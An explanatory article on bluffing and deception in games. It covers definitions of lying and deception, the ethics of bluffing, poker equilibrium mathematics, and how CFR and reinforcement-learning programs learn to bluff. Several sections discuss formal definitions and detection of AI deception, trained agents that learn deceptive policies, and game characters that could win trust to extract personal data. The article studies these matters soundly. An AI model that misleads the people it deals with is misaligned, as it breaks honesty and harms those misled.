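# Bluffing and Deception in Games: Computational Models, Measurement and the Risks of Learned Deceptive Strategies

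## What counts as a bluff, a lie and a deception in a game

Bluffing means acting as though one's hidden position were stronger than it is, or at least different. In poker, for example, a player with poor cards bets heavily so that opponents with better cards fold. Mathematicians modelled poker long before computers could play it well. Programs now bluff at poker and at Stratego, a board game in which each player sees only the backs of the other's pieces. They also bargain in Diplomacy, a game of privately negotiated alliances, and argue in Werewolf, a party game in which a secret minority tries to pass for ordinary villagers. Many of these programs mislead their opponents although nobody instructed them to. Whether that counts as deception depends on the definition, and researchers use several that classify even ordinary moves differently.

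### The vocabulary of games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a plan of play that covers every situation that could arise. *Deception in Game Theory* (Davis, 2016) includes the example of matching pennies, in which two players each show a coin; one wins if the faces match and the other wins if they differ. A player who always shows heads will lose to anyone who notices. To avoid being predictable, a player can use a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, in this case one half each.

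If both players mix half and half, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Theorists already knew that many games have no equilibrium if every player must settle on a single action. The mathematician John Nash proved that finite games always have one if players may randomise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* explains.

Matching pennies and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, both players can gain or lose together, as a buyer and a seller do when they reach or miss a deal. This difference affects how to judge a strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, against any opponent. A strategy's exploitability is how far its average result falls below that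 value when the opponent plays the best response to it.

Poker adds hidden information, which Davis divides into two kinds. A player has imperfect information if an opponent has moved unseen, so that the player cannot tell which of several positions the game is in. An example is Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which the players keep separate boards and only a referee sees both. A player has incomplete information if they lack some fact about their opponents, such as their payoffs or the actions open to them. Theorists can treat such a fact as a card that chance deals at the start, so "imperfect-information game" often covers any game in which one player knows something relevant that another does not, such as a card or a secret role. Davis argues that deception requires both hidden information and some ability to influence what the opponent perceives.

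Reinforcement learning is a machine-learning method that trains a program by trial and error, making rewarded behaviour more likely. In self-play, a program trains by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does. The designer supplies the rules and the score, but doesn't have to supply examples of good play or instructions about bluffing.

### Bluffs, lies and misleading truths

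Poker players define a bluff as a bet or raise with a hand that the player does not think is the best. Under this definition, the bet or raise is a bluff whether or not it fools an opponent.

Lying is narrower, because it requires words or some other conventional sign. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false, made to another person with the intention that they believe it is true. A statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it, whereas deception requires that someone end up with a false belief. By this definition of lying, a large bet is hardly a lie, because the bettor has stated nothing, although card players use the word more loosely.

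A speaker can also deceive without saying anything false. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former partner Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also went out with him last night. Philosophers call this a palter. It is a kind of equivocation, which means misleading someone through vague, partial or evasive statements without asserting anything false. In a double bluff, the speaker tells a distrustful listener the truth and relies on not being believed.

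### Effect, intent and the announced strategy

The simplest way to define deception is by its effect. In the broadest version, which the encyclopedia credits to the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, to deceive is to cause a false belief, let one persist, or deprive someone of a true one, intentionally or not. Writers on AI like such definitions because they avoid the question of what a machine intends. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, counts a signal as deceptive if it leads a receiver to a false belief and to actions that benefit the system that sent it. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) notes that this definition does not require the AI to have beliefs or goals of its own.

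Most philosophers want more than an effect. The standard view, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends to people who study the insides of AI models, is that a deceiver causes the false belief intentionally. Someone who misleads by accident has deceived nobody. But this brings back the question about machines, and Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, tried to answer it without any appeal to a mind. They represent a game as a causal diagram. Some points in the diagram stand for chance events, some for decisions and some for payoffs, and arrows show what influences what and who can observe what. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, give the resulting definition in three conditions. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if:

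1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. S does not believe that the proposition is true.

Belief and intention have technical meanings here. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition was false. An agent causes an outcome intentionally if bringing about that outcome was its reason for choosing its policy. The test is whether the agent would be content with some other policy if the outcome were guaranteed to happen anyway.

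Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, apply the definition to a small war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. T scores 1 point for attacking a weak S or for leaving a strong one alone. S scores 2 points if T does not attack, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats.

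Now let S be weak. S defends, and T holds back. T would also have held back if it had seen that S was strong, but would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak, so T falsely believes that S is strong. S does not believe this. Always defending earns S 2.9 points on average against this opponent, while the honest policy of retreating when weak earns 2.8. If T had been certain to hold back regardless, the honest policy would have earned 3, and S would have preferred it. S therefore chose the dishonest policy with the intention of preventing an attack. All three conditions hold, and we can establish this without examining either player's internal workings.

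In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) define non-deceptive play as following a fixed mixed strategy that is public knowledge. Announcing each action in advance would be more open, but in a game like matching pennies it would let the opponent win. They regard randomising as mere unpredictability, although earlier work often treated it as the mathematical form of deception, with the bluff in a simplified poker as the usual example. In their account, deception develops over repeated rounds. The opponent keeps a count of the player's past actions and expects more of the same, and the player builds up that expectation in order to break it, as a pool shark plays badly until somebody bets money. They call the extra payoff over the best publicly known fixed strategy the "deception bonus".

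### Three cases

The definitions give different results when applied to the same moves. The first column below is a poker bluff by a player who follows an equilibrium strategy. The second is a palter in Werewolf by a werewolf under suspicion, who truthfully says, "I voted to expel Clara yesterday, and Clara was a werewolf". Clara was a teammate who would have been lost anyway. The third is a bet on a weak hand by a program that consists of a table of betting probabilities, learned by trial and error, with no representation of an opponent.

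| Definition | Equilibrium bluff | True but misleading statement | Program with no opponent model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the action | A bluff | Not a bluff: there is no bet | A bluff |
| By the effect | Depends on what counts as a false belief | Deception, if the villagers fall for it | Deception, if the opponent falls for it |
| By intent, with behavioural tests | Deception if the opponent folds, with a difficulty over intention | Deception, if the villagers fall for it | Deception, if the folds explain why training produced the bluff |
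| By departure from an announced strategy | Not deception | Outside the model, which has no statements | Not deception while the table stays fixed |

The equilibrium bluff is the hard case to classify. Suppose that one in four of a player's large bets is a bluff and that the opponent knows this. Faced with a large bet, the opponent correctly puts the chance of a strong hand at three in four. If beliefs come in degrees, the opponent has no false belief. But the opponent still has to call or fold, and one who folds the better hand has acted just as if the bettor had been strong, which counts as a false belief under Ward and colleagues' test. T in the war game is in the same position, since T may know that one defender in ten is weak.

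Both readings are valid, but they serve different purposes. The odds show whether a strategy depends on the opponent's ignorance. An equilibrium bluff does not depend on it, since the player could publish the strategy and lose nothing, so Ahmadi and colleagues can exclude it. The behavioural reading identifies the particular hands in which hiding a card changed what the opponent did.

The test for intention also has trouble with poker. In the war game, always defending does strictly better than honesty. But a poker player who bluffs with a given hand only some of the time is usually indifferent, at equilibrium, between bluffing and checking (declining to bet), because if one did better, the player would choose it every time. The test depends on what would change if the opponent's decision were guaranteed, so it gives no clear answer when the honest alternative is already just as good without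 that guarantee. One can fall back on ordinary language and say that the point of a bluff is obviously to make people fold, which is reasonable but gives up some of the precision that the formal definition was meant to provide.

The werewolf's remark is easier to classify. It is not a lie, but every definition that concerns beliefs counts it as deception if the villagers are taken in. Only the poker player's definition and the announced-strategy definition don't cover it, because both are about moves. Ahmadi and colleagues' idea could be extended to talk. Villagers who know how often werewolves make such remarks would then have no grounds for complaint. But a player who gave helpful answers all evening in order to gain an advantage from one of them would be deceiving the others as a pool shark does.

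Whether a program can deceive depends on the definition. On the traditional philosophical view it cannot, because it cannot intend anyone to believe anything. On a definition by effect, it deceives whenever it misleads someone. Ward and colleagues' definition depends on whether the program would have arrived at a different policy if opponents had folded regardless. If it would, the folds are the reason for the bluffs, whether or not anything in the program represents an opponent. Sahbane and colleagues used a minimal form of reinforcement learning to train S in their war game against a T whose policy never changed. With no safeguard in place, S learned to always defend, and their checking procedure, which goes through every possible setting of the game, classed the policy as deceptive. The procedure does not look for a model of T inside S.

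The definition applies only to agents, which in this framework are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different consequences. A finished table of probabilities does not adapt, but the process that produced it did, so the definition seems to apply to the program and its training taken together. Starace and colleagues instead assess intent at the level of design. Under their standard, an algorithm intends an outcome if causing that outcome is the reason for its structure, so it is unclear whether a program built only to win chips intends to deceive when it discovers bluffing for itself.

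*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* sensibly separates classifying risks from explaining behaviour. A broad definition of deception by its effect is useful for classifying risks, since a person who has been misled is no better off if the program did so without any intent to deceive. The definition is too coarse to establish why a system behaved as it did, and in particular whether the system selected the behaviour because it misleads.

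Researchers who study games have not agreed on definitions of bluffing, lying or deception, and many do not define them. In a systematic review called *Deceptive Algorithms in Games*, Starace, Tafoya, Singh and Soule (2026) screened 97 papers and excluded 79 that concerned deception outside games, such as in advertising or propaganda. Of the remaining 18, about eleven (61%) gave a formal or contextual definition of deception and about seven (39%) relied on an assumed understanding, though the sample is too small for the percentages to carry much weight. The review's more useful finding may be that work on tabletop and hidden-role games, on cybersecurity and on AI-driven game environments has developed in three largely separate streams with no common vocabulary or measures, so a "deception rate" from one stream may have little in common with one from another.

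### Do players consent to being bluffed?

Hardly anyone thinks that bluffing at poker is wrong. The usual explanation is that the players have agreed to it.

1. The rules of poker allow a player to bet in a way that misrepresents the hand.
2. Everyone at the table knows this, and knows that the others know it.
3. A person who freely sits down with that knowledge consents to the rules, and so to the bluffs.
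4. A person who consents to something suffers no wrong by it.
5. Therefore a bluff at the table wrongs nobody.

The fourth premise goes back at least to the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who held that "no Wrong is done to him that is willing". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that a falsehood told to someone who has agreed to hear falsehoods is not a lie. The second premise is a weaker version of a common assumption in game theory. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the full version, in which "all players know that" can be repeated in front of the relevant facts any number of times.

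The argument became controversial when people applied it outside card games. In a 1968 essay excerpted in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, Albert Carr maintained that the "ethics of business are game ethics" and that most business bluffing reflects no worse on a person than bluffing at poker. In *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, Strudler (2023) examines the argument as it applies to the common practice of lying about the worst price one would accept.

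Some critics hold that nobody can consent to a lie. Consent has to be informed, so the liar would have to disclose the truth, which would leave nothing to lie about. Strudler answers that this argument rules out only consent to a particular lie. If I ask your permission to tell you one lie in the next five minutes, among many other remarks, you can agree and I can still fool you. He also points to a parlour game, Liar, Liar, in which players score by telling each other successful lies about their own lives. It would be absurd for a player to complain halfway through that he had never agreed to be lied to.

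So people can consent to being lied to, but Strudler sees no good reason to think they do so in business. The third premise therefore fails there, because agreeing to an activity does not mean agreeing to everything that tends to go with it. Someone who accepts a lift from a man who sometimes drives drunk has not consented to a drunken crash, and someone who walks into a car dealership has not consented to the dealer's lies.

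Consent to bluffing may not be needed even in poker. Strudler imagines a puritanical player, Paolo, who joins a game after announcing that bluffing is wrong and that he does not consent to it. The others laugh and deal him in. Paolo has not consented, yet it still seems acceptable to bluff him. Strudler argues that Paolo has assumed the risk. He exposed himself to it knowingly and voluntarily, and it is fair to impose it on him because the others can hardly be expected to change their game for him. On these grounds Strudler defends some lies about reservation prices, provided the setting is suitably fair.

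This improves on consent, but the word "knowingly" keeps the second premise, which is the weakest part of the extension to ordinary life. McBain (2003) makes this point in *The Moral Poker Face* against László Mérő, who had combined game theory with Kantian ethics to argue that bluffing is permissible in everyday situations. Mérő's argument requires people to know that bluffing is part of the game, and in everyday situations they don't. McBain adds that even with a proviso to supply this knowledge, the resulting strategies do not guarantee an equilibrium. Two hardened negotiators who each expect the other to misstate his limits may be in much the same position as poker players, but a customer who thinks the salesman is giving advice does not know that bluffing is part of the exchange.

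Even within a game, players can face deception they don't know to expect. Starace and colleagues describe computer-controlled characters that win a player's trust and could then draw out personal information, with consequences beyond the game. A player may expect such a character to lie about treasure, but nothing in the rules would lead them to expect it to seek their home address.

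## Why optimal play includes bluffing, shown in three-card poker

The mathematician John von Neumann was analysing poker as early as 1926. He and the economist Oskar Morgenstern later gave it a large section of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that founded game theory. They found two motives for bluffing, as Guazzini and Vilone recount in *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games* (2009). The first is to look strong when weak, so that a better hand folds. The second is to look weak when strong, and here the bluff pays off in other hands. A strong hand earns extra chips only if somebody calls the bet, and nobody would call a player who bet only strong hands, so occasional bluffs give opponents a reason to call. *Bayesian Poker* (2013) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern's phrase for this purpose: "to create uncertainty in [the] opponent's mind".

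### Von Neumann's model

In the game that Ferguson and Ferguson describe in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, two players each put one chip, the ante, into the pot and receive a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand. If the first player checks, the players compare hands and the higher one takes the pot. The first player can instead bet a fixed amount, and the second player can then only fold or call.

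Suppose the bet is two chips, the same as the pot. At equilibrium, the first player bets with hands above 7/9 or below 1/9 and checks with the rest, so one bet in three is a bluff. The second player calls with hands above 5/9. The first player wins 1/9 of a chip per hand on average.

The player bluffs with the very worst hands. Ferguson and Ferguson remark that professional gamblers know this, and they give a rough explanation. A bluff usually loses if the opponent calls, so it hardly matters which poor hand the player bluffs with. The player should check mediocre hands instead, because they sometimes win when the players compare hands.

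The numbers illustrate both of von Neumann's motives for bluffing. The worst possible hand wins nothing if its holder checks. If its holder bets, the second player folds 5/9 of the time, and the bluffer wins the pot of two chips. The second player calls the other 4/9 of the time, and the bluffer loses two chips. The bluff therefore gains 2/9 of a chip on average. The second motive involves the second player's hands between 5/9 and 7/9, which beat a bluff but lose to any other bet the first player makes. If the first player stopped bluffing and the second player knew it, the second player would fold all of these hands, and the first player's strong hands would no longer win chips from those calls.

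Bernasconi, Lorenz and Spöhel, in *Von Neumann and Newman poker with a flip of hand values*, call bluffing "a game-theoretic necessity" in this model, and their variant with a biased coin helps show why. The coin is tossed whenever the players compare hands, and it makes the lower hand win with probability q. As q rises from zero, the second player has more reason to call with a poor hand, and the first player bluffs less. At q = 1/3 the second player calls every bet and the first player stops bluffing, yet the first player's expected share of the pot has risen from 5/9 to 7/12. This doesn't completely isolate the second motive, since a bluff can't win by a fold against someone who always calls. But it fits the idea that players bluff to induce calls, and don't need to once the coin gives their opponents enough reason to call.

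In von Neumann's solution, only the deal is random, and a player either always bluffs with a given hand or never does. This depends on having a single bet size. Norman, in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, shows that the equilibrium no longer exists if the first player can choose among many possible bets, and gives a modified solution in which the player bluffs at random with low hands.

### The bluffing rule

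The usual way to find how often a player should bluff is to look for the frequency at which the opponent's expected payoff is the same for calling and folding. Let p be the pot before the bet and b the bet, where the chips already in the pot count as belonging to neither player.

Take the caller first. Suppose that a share x of the bets are bluffs, and that the caller has a middling hand, which beats every bluff and loses to every strong hand. Calling wins p + b with probability x and loses b otherwise, while folding wins and loses nothing. The two are equal when

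x(p + b) − (1 − x)b = 0, so x = b/(p + 2b).

In *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019) consider a bet of $10 into a pot of $30. A caller can win $40 or lose $10, so calling is profitable if the caller expects to win more than 10/(30 + 20), or one fifth, of the time.

Now take the bluffer, whose hand is worthless unless the opponent folds. If the opponent calls with probability y, a bluff wins p with probability 1 − y and loses b with probability y. It breaks even when

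(1 − y)p − yb = 0, so y = p/(p + b).

An equilibrium usually needs both conditions, for the same reason that matching pennies needs a random choice. If the bettor bluffs less often than the first formula requires, the caller should fold every middling hand. Every bluff against those hands then succeeds, so the bettor should bluff with all the weak hands. The caller should then always call, so the bettor should stop bluffing. The two frequencies above are the only ones at which neither player has a reason to change strategy.

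Optimal players bluff more and call less when bets are larger. For a bet of half the pot, a quarter of the bets are bluffs and the opponent calls two thirds of the time. For a bet the size of the pot, a third of the bets are bluffs and the opponent calls half the time.

The first formula gives the share of bets that are bluffs. How often a player should bluff with a weak hand also depends on how common strong hands are. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the conversion for a bet of one unit. If the potential bluffer appears to have the better hand with probability 0.25 and the bet equals the pot, the player should bluff with one in six weak hands. Ganzfried and Chiswick describe a game in which strong hands are more common. The bettor holds either the best card or the worst, with equal probability, and the opponent always holds a middling one. The bettor should bet every strong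 hand and half of the weak ones. In both cases, a third of the bets are bluffs.

The calling formula applies only to hands that could beat the bluff. For a pot-sized bet it gives one half, but the second player in von Neumann's model calls only 4/9 of the time. This is because the best bluffing hand, 1/9, would beat any lower hand without a bet, so the first player gains nothing by making those lower hands fold. The other 8/9 of hands beat it, and the second player calls with exactly half of them.

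The formula can also fail outright. If the bettor always holds the best card and the opponent always holds the worst, the opponent should never call. To test less extreme cases, Ganzfried and Chiswick generated 100,000 small games with ten cards, randomly varying each player's chances of holding each card, and computed an equilibrium for each game. With pot-sized bets, the single calling frequency that best fitted the solutions was 46.6%, fairly close to the formula's 50%. The opponent should call less when the bettor tends to have stronger cards, and taking account of this reduced the squared error by a further 56%.

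### Kuhn poker

Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) reduces the game to three cards, so a reader can check every decision by hand. The cards are a Jack, a Queen and a King (Kuhn numbered them 1, 2 and 3). Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. Each player then has one chip to bet, and the betting can go in five ways.

| First player | Second player | First player's reply | Result |
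| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks | Checks | | Higher card wins 1 |
| Checks | Bets | Folds | Second player wins 1 |
| Checks | Bets | Calls | Higher card wins 2 |
| Bets | Folds | | First player wins 1 |
| Bets | Calls | | Higher card wins 2 |

Even this game gives the first player 27 complete plans and the second player 64, but most of them are bad or unnecessary. Nobody should call with the Jack or fold the King. Betting the Queen is also pointless, since an opponent with the Jack will fold and one with the King will call. Five decisions remain: how often the first player bets the Jack, bets the King and calls with the Queen, and how often the second player bets the Jack and calls with the Queen.

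The first player has a whole family of equilibrium strategies. To get one of them, choose any number α from 0 to 1/3, and then:

- with the Jack, bet with probability α, and otherwise check and fold to a bet;
- with the Queen, check, and call a bet with probability α + 1/3;
- with the King, bet with probability 3α, and otherwise check and call a bet.

The second player has only one equilibrium strategy:

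- with the Jack, bet with probability 1/3 after a check, and fold to a bet;
- with the Queen, check after a check, and call a bet with probability 1/3;
- with the King, always bet or call.

The first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, whichever α they choose. The calculation is shortest at α = 0, where the first player always opens with a check. Each of the six possible deals is equally likely.

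| First player's card | Second player's card | What happens after the check | First player's average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jack | Queen | Second player checks | −1 |
| Jack | King | Second player bets, first player folds | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | Second player bluffs a third of the time, first player calls a third of the bluffs | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | Second player bets, first player calls a third of the time | −4/3 |
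| King | Jack | Second player bluffs a third of the time, first player calls | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | Second player checks | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3, and dividing by six gives an average of −1/18. Kuhn attributed the loss to having to act first. In von Neumann's model, where the second player cannot bet, the first player wins on average.

The bluffing rule accounts for all of these probabilities. The pot is two chips and the bet is one, so one bet in four should be a bluff and the opponent should call two times in three. If the second player holds the Queen, the first player is equally likely to hold the Jack or the King and bets them with probabilities α and 3α, so one bet in four is a bluff. If the first player holds the Queen instead, the second player bets the Jack a third of the time and the King always, so again one bet in four is a bluff.

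In optimal play, either player's bluff is called two-thirds of the time. When the first player bluffs with the Jack, the second player is equally likely to hold the Queen or the King, and calls a third of the time with the Queen and always with the King. When the second player bluffs after a check, the first player is less likely to hold the King than the Queen if their strategy includes sometimes opening with a bet on the King. To make up for this, the first player calls more often with the Queen, with probability α + 1/3, which keeps the overall rate at two-thirds for every value of α.

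Kuhn solved his game on paper. Larger games need algorithms that search for an equilibrium, and the strategies that those algorithms find also bluff.

### The price of never bluffing

Suppose the second player never bluffs by betting the Jack. After a check, a bet then always means the King, so the first player can safely fold every Queen. The first player should also bet every King. Kuhn's table of payoffs shows that the second player can then do no better than to keep calling with the Queen a third of the time, and still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand. If the second player never calls with the Queen, or always does, the loss rises to 1/6.

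At equilibrium the second player would have won 1/18 of a chip per hand. The difference of 1/9 is the strategy's exploitability, and all of it comes from the deal in which the first player has the Queen and the second has the Jack. In this deal, a first player who folds every Queen to a bet wins one chip from the honest opponent. Against an opponent who bluffs a third of the time, the same player loses a chip in a third of these deals and wins one in the rest, for an average win of 1/3 of a chip. The first player therefore wins 2/3 of a chip less against the bluffer in this deal, which occurs one time in six, so the difference averages 1/9 of a chip per hand.

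Bluffing too much also lowers the bluffer's payoff. The table below uses the same payoffs and assumes that the second player plays all other cards as at equilibrium.

| How often the second player bets the Jack after a check | A best reply | First player's average per hand | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | Bet every King, fold every Queen to a bet | +1/18 | 1/9 |
| One time in three | Any equilibrium strategy | −1/18 | 0 |
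| Two times in three | Check every King, call with every Queen | +1/18 | 1/9 |
| Always | Check every King, call with every Queen | +1/6 | 2/9 |

Exploitability grows linearly as the bluffing frequency moves away from one third in either direction, so a small error in the frequency leads to only a small loss. Exploitability is also a worst-case measure. If the first player sticks to an equilibrium strategy and calls two bluffs in three, the second player's bluffs break even, and the second player loses nothing by giving them up. A player who never bluffs does worse only if the opponent notices or already folds too many Queens.

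A strategy can be exploitable without being what Ferguson and Ferguson call a "mistake", which is a strategy that does worse than the value of the game against some equilibrium strategy of the opponent. Folding the King is a mistake in this sense, but it isn't a mistake for the second player never to bluff with the Jack, because every equilibrium strategy of the first player still earns exactly the value of the game. The first player can earn more only by leaving equilibrium, and then becomes exploitable too.

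The first player, on the other hand, can play optimally without bluffing. The strategy with α = 0 never bets the Jack and is as good as any other in the family, but it also never opens with a bet on the King. Kuhn calls passing with the King "underbidding", and all but the two extreme strategies in the family combine it with bluffing. To play optimally, a first player who bets the King must bet the Jack a third as often. One who always bets the King and never bluffs loses at least 1/9 of a chip per hand to a good opponent, twice the equilibrium loss.

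Whether optimal play requires bluffing also depends on the size of the bet. Kuhn extended the solution to any ante and bet, and found that once the bet is at least twice the ante, there is an equilibrium in which neither player bluffs. By the calling formula, a bluff that large doesn't profit if the opponent calls half the time. When the second player holds the Jack, the first player holds the King half the time and calls with it, so the first player can fold every Queen without making bluffs profitable. Bluffing is therefore necessary in von Neumann's game and at Kuhn's original stakes, but not in every game with hidden cards.

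### What the model leaves out

At equilibrium, no player is systematically fooled. A player who folds a Queen when the opponent bets with a Jack loses a pot that calling would have won, but was right to expect one bet in four to be a bluff.

The model also leaves out talk. Players can only bet, check, call and fold, and a failed bluff costs a chip. Saying "I have the King" risks no chips, and a player holding the Jack could say it just as easily. The bluffing rule balances what a bet can win against what it can lose, so it doesn't cover statements that risk no chips.

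The rule also doesn't cover how to play against an opponent who errs. Ganzfried and Chiswick point out that if the opponent calls less often than p/(p + b), a player can profit by bluffing with every weak hand, and that if the opponent calls more often, the player should not bluff at all. In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player bets every King, never bets the Jack and folds every Queen to a bet. The second player's equilibrium strategy wins its usual 1/18 of a chip per hand against this opponent. Betting every Jack after a check and folding every Queen to a bet wins 1/3 of a chip per hand, six times as much. This larger profit lasts only while the opponent keeps believing that a bet means the King, so it depends on a false belief, unlike the profit from the equilibrium bluff.

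## How game-playing programs come to bluff without being told to

Programs for games larger than Kuhn's look for an equilibrium by playing against themselves and correcting their mistakes. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the method behind the strongest poker programs. CFR contains no instruction about bluffing, and it is simple enough that a reader can follow the calculations and see how a bluff arises.

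### Regret matching

Regret in this setting is how much better the player would have done with a different action. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, explain it with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. A player who shows rock against paper loses a dollar. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won a dollar, so the player's regret is 1 for not playing paper and 2 for not playing scissors.

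A rule called regret matching adds up these regrets over all past rounds. It then chooses the next action at random, in proportion to the totals, and ignores any total below zero. If R(a) is the total for action a, then

probability of a = max(R(a), 0) ÷ the sum of max(R(b), 0) over all actions b.

If no total is positive, every action gets the same probability. After the round above, the player shows paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3, and never shows rock. Always choosing the action with the largest total would make the player predictable.

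CFR extends regret matching to games with several moves. An information set is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart, such as all those in which the player holds the Jack and the opponent has checked. CFR keeps a separate total for each action at each information set. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets with two actions each, so CFR needs only 24 totals. Regret matching could also work on complete plans. The first player in Kuhn poker has 27 of these and the second has 64, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game.

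Each round of CFR has four steps:

1. At every information set, calculate the average payoff of each action, assuming that both players otherwise follow their current strategies.
2. Subtract the average payoff of the current strategy at that point. The difference is the action's regret for this round.
3. Multiply the regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to that point, leaving out the player's own choices.
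4. Add the result to the action's total, and use the formula above to set the strategy for the next round.

The word "counterfactual" refers to the third step, which calculates as though the player had set out to reach that point. If the calculation also counted the player's own choices, a situation that the current strategy avoids would get no weight, and the program would never learn how to handle it.

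### A bluff appears

Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker holds the Jack and the first player has checked. The first player currently opens every hand with a check, folds every Queen to a bet and calls with every King. If the second player's totals are 1/2 for checking and 0 for betting, perhaps because the first player called more often in earlier rounds, the formula gives a bluffing probability of zero.

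The first player holds either the Queen or the King, and each of these deals has probability 1/6.

| First player's card | Probability | Second player's result from checking | Second player's result from betting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queen | 1/6 | −1 | +1 |
| King | 1/6 | −1 | −2 |
| Weighted sum | | −1/3 | −1/6 |

The current strategy always checks, so its value is −1/3. The regret for betting is −1/6 − (−1/3) = 1/6, and the regret for checking is zero. The new totals are 1/2 for checking and 1/6 for betting, so the second player will now bluff with probability

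(1/6) ÷ (1/2 + 1/6) = 1/4.

The program has learned only that betting the Jack in this position loses less than checking. The bluff loses half a chip on average, while checking loses a whole chip.

If the first player goes on folding every Queen, a second update raises the bluffing probability to 7/18, or about 39%. But the first player's totals are changing too. Let b be the probability that the second player bluffs with the Jack, and c the probability that the first player calls with the Queen. The same arithmetic gives two differences:

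- for the second player with the Jack, betting beats checking by (1 − 3c)/6;
- for the first player with the Queen, calling beats folding by (3b − 1)/6.

The first player's total for calling starts to rise once b exceeds 1/3, as 7/18 does, and the second player's total for bluffing starts to fall once c exceeds 1/3. Both differences are zero only when b and c equal 1/3, which is Kuhn's equilibrium for a first player who always opens with a check.

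### Why the average approaches equilibrium

The current strategies need not settle at these values and can overshoot and swing back. The theory guarantees only that the average strategy over all rounds converges, a point that Neller and Lanctot warn people often misunderstand.

Let v be the first player's average payoff over all rounds, and suppose that neither player's average regret exceeds some small number ε. This means no single strategy, used in every round, would have earned either player more than ε extra per round.

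1. Using one strategy against a changing opponent gives the same average result as using it against the opponent's average strategy.
2. So nothing the first player could do against the second player's average strategy earns more than v + ε.
3. By the same reasoning, nothing the second player could do against the first player's average strategy holds the first player below v − ε.
4. If both players use their average strategies, neither can therefore gain more than 2ε by changing.

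*Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) describes this result as well known. It requires a two-player zero-sum game, since the third step treats the second player's gain as the first player's loss. Zinkevich and colleagues added a proof that reducing regret separately at every information set also reduces it for the whole game. Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018) explain in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that, under regret matching, total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. Average regret therefore shrinks towards zero, and quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound on the error.

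The guarantee doesn't determine which equilibrium the program will reach. When *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) applied CFR to Kuhn poker, the average strategy drifted along the family of equilibria during training. *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker* (2018) reports that in von Neumann's poker, the simplest versions of CFR find one of many equilibria, effectively at random. Depending partly on chance during training, a first player in Kuhn poker could therefore end up bluffing with a third of its Jacks or with hardly any, and play perfectly either way.

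### From CFR to Libratus and Pluribus

In 2007 Zinkevich and colleagues solved simplified versions of Texas hold'em with 10<sup>12</sup> states, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods could handle. Brown and colleagues reported in 2019 that every top poker program of the previous seven years had used CFR. One of them, Libratus, beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, where players may bet any amount up to all their chips. Its successor, Pluribus, reached a superhuman level in the six-player game in 2019, although the guarantee above does not extend to six players.

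Both programs also re-solved parts of the game during play, once they knew which situation they were in. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) call this step key to the superhuman results and note that Pluribus depended on poker-specific shortcuts. Researchers are still refining CFR, for example in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025).

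### Bluffing by trial and error

CFR needs the rules of the game and calculates what every action would have earned. A reinforcement learner can do without both, because it learns from the results of the actions it tries. In *Learning to Bluff*, published the year CFR appeared, Hurwitz and Marwala (2007) trained four such agents on Lerpa, a trick-taking card game in which each player first decides whether to play the hand or fold. Anyone who plays and takes no tricks incurs a penalty. An early version of the agent soon learned never to play at all, and the researchers had to force it to play its first 200 hands.

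Hurwitz and Marwala take their example of a bluff from one deal that the agents played repeatedly. An agent named Randy stayed in with one low trump and two poor cards. Roderick, who had a high trump and an ace, folded. AIden, with two high trumps, then took every trick. After enough losses Randy began to fold, and Roderick immediately started to play. Hurwitz and Marwala conclude that Randy's bluff had been keeping Roderick out. That seems right, but Randy lost chips by bluffing and gave it up, so the deal is better evidence that the agents reacted to each other's bets than that they had learned to profit from misleading bets.

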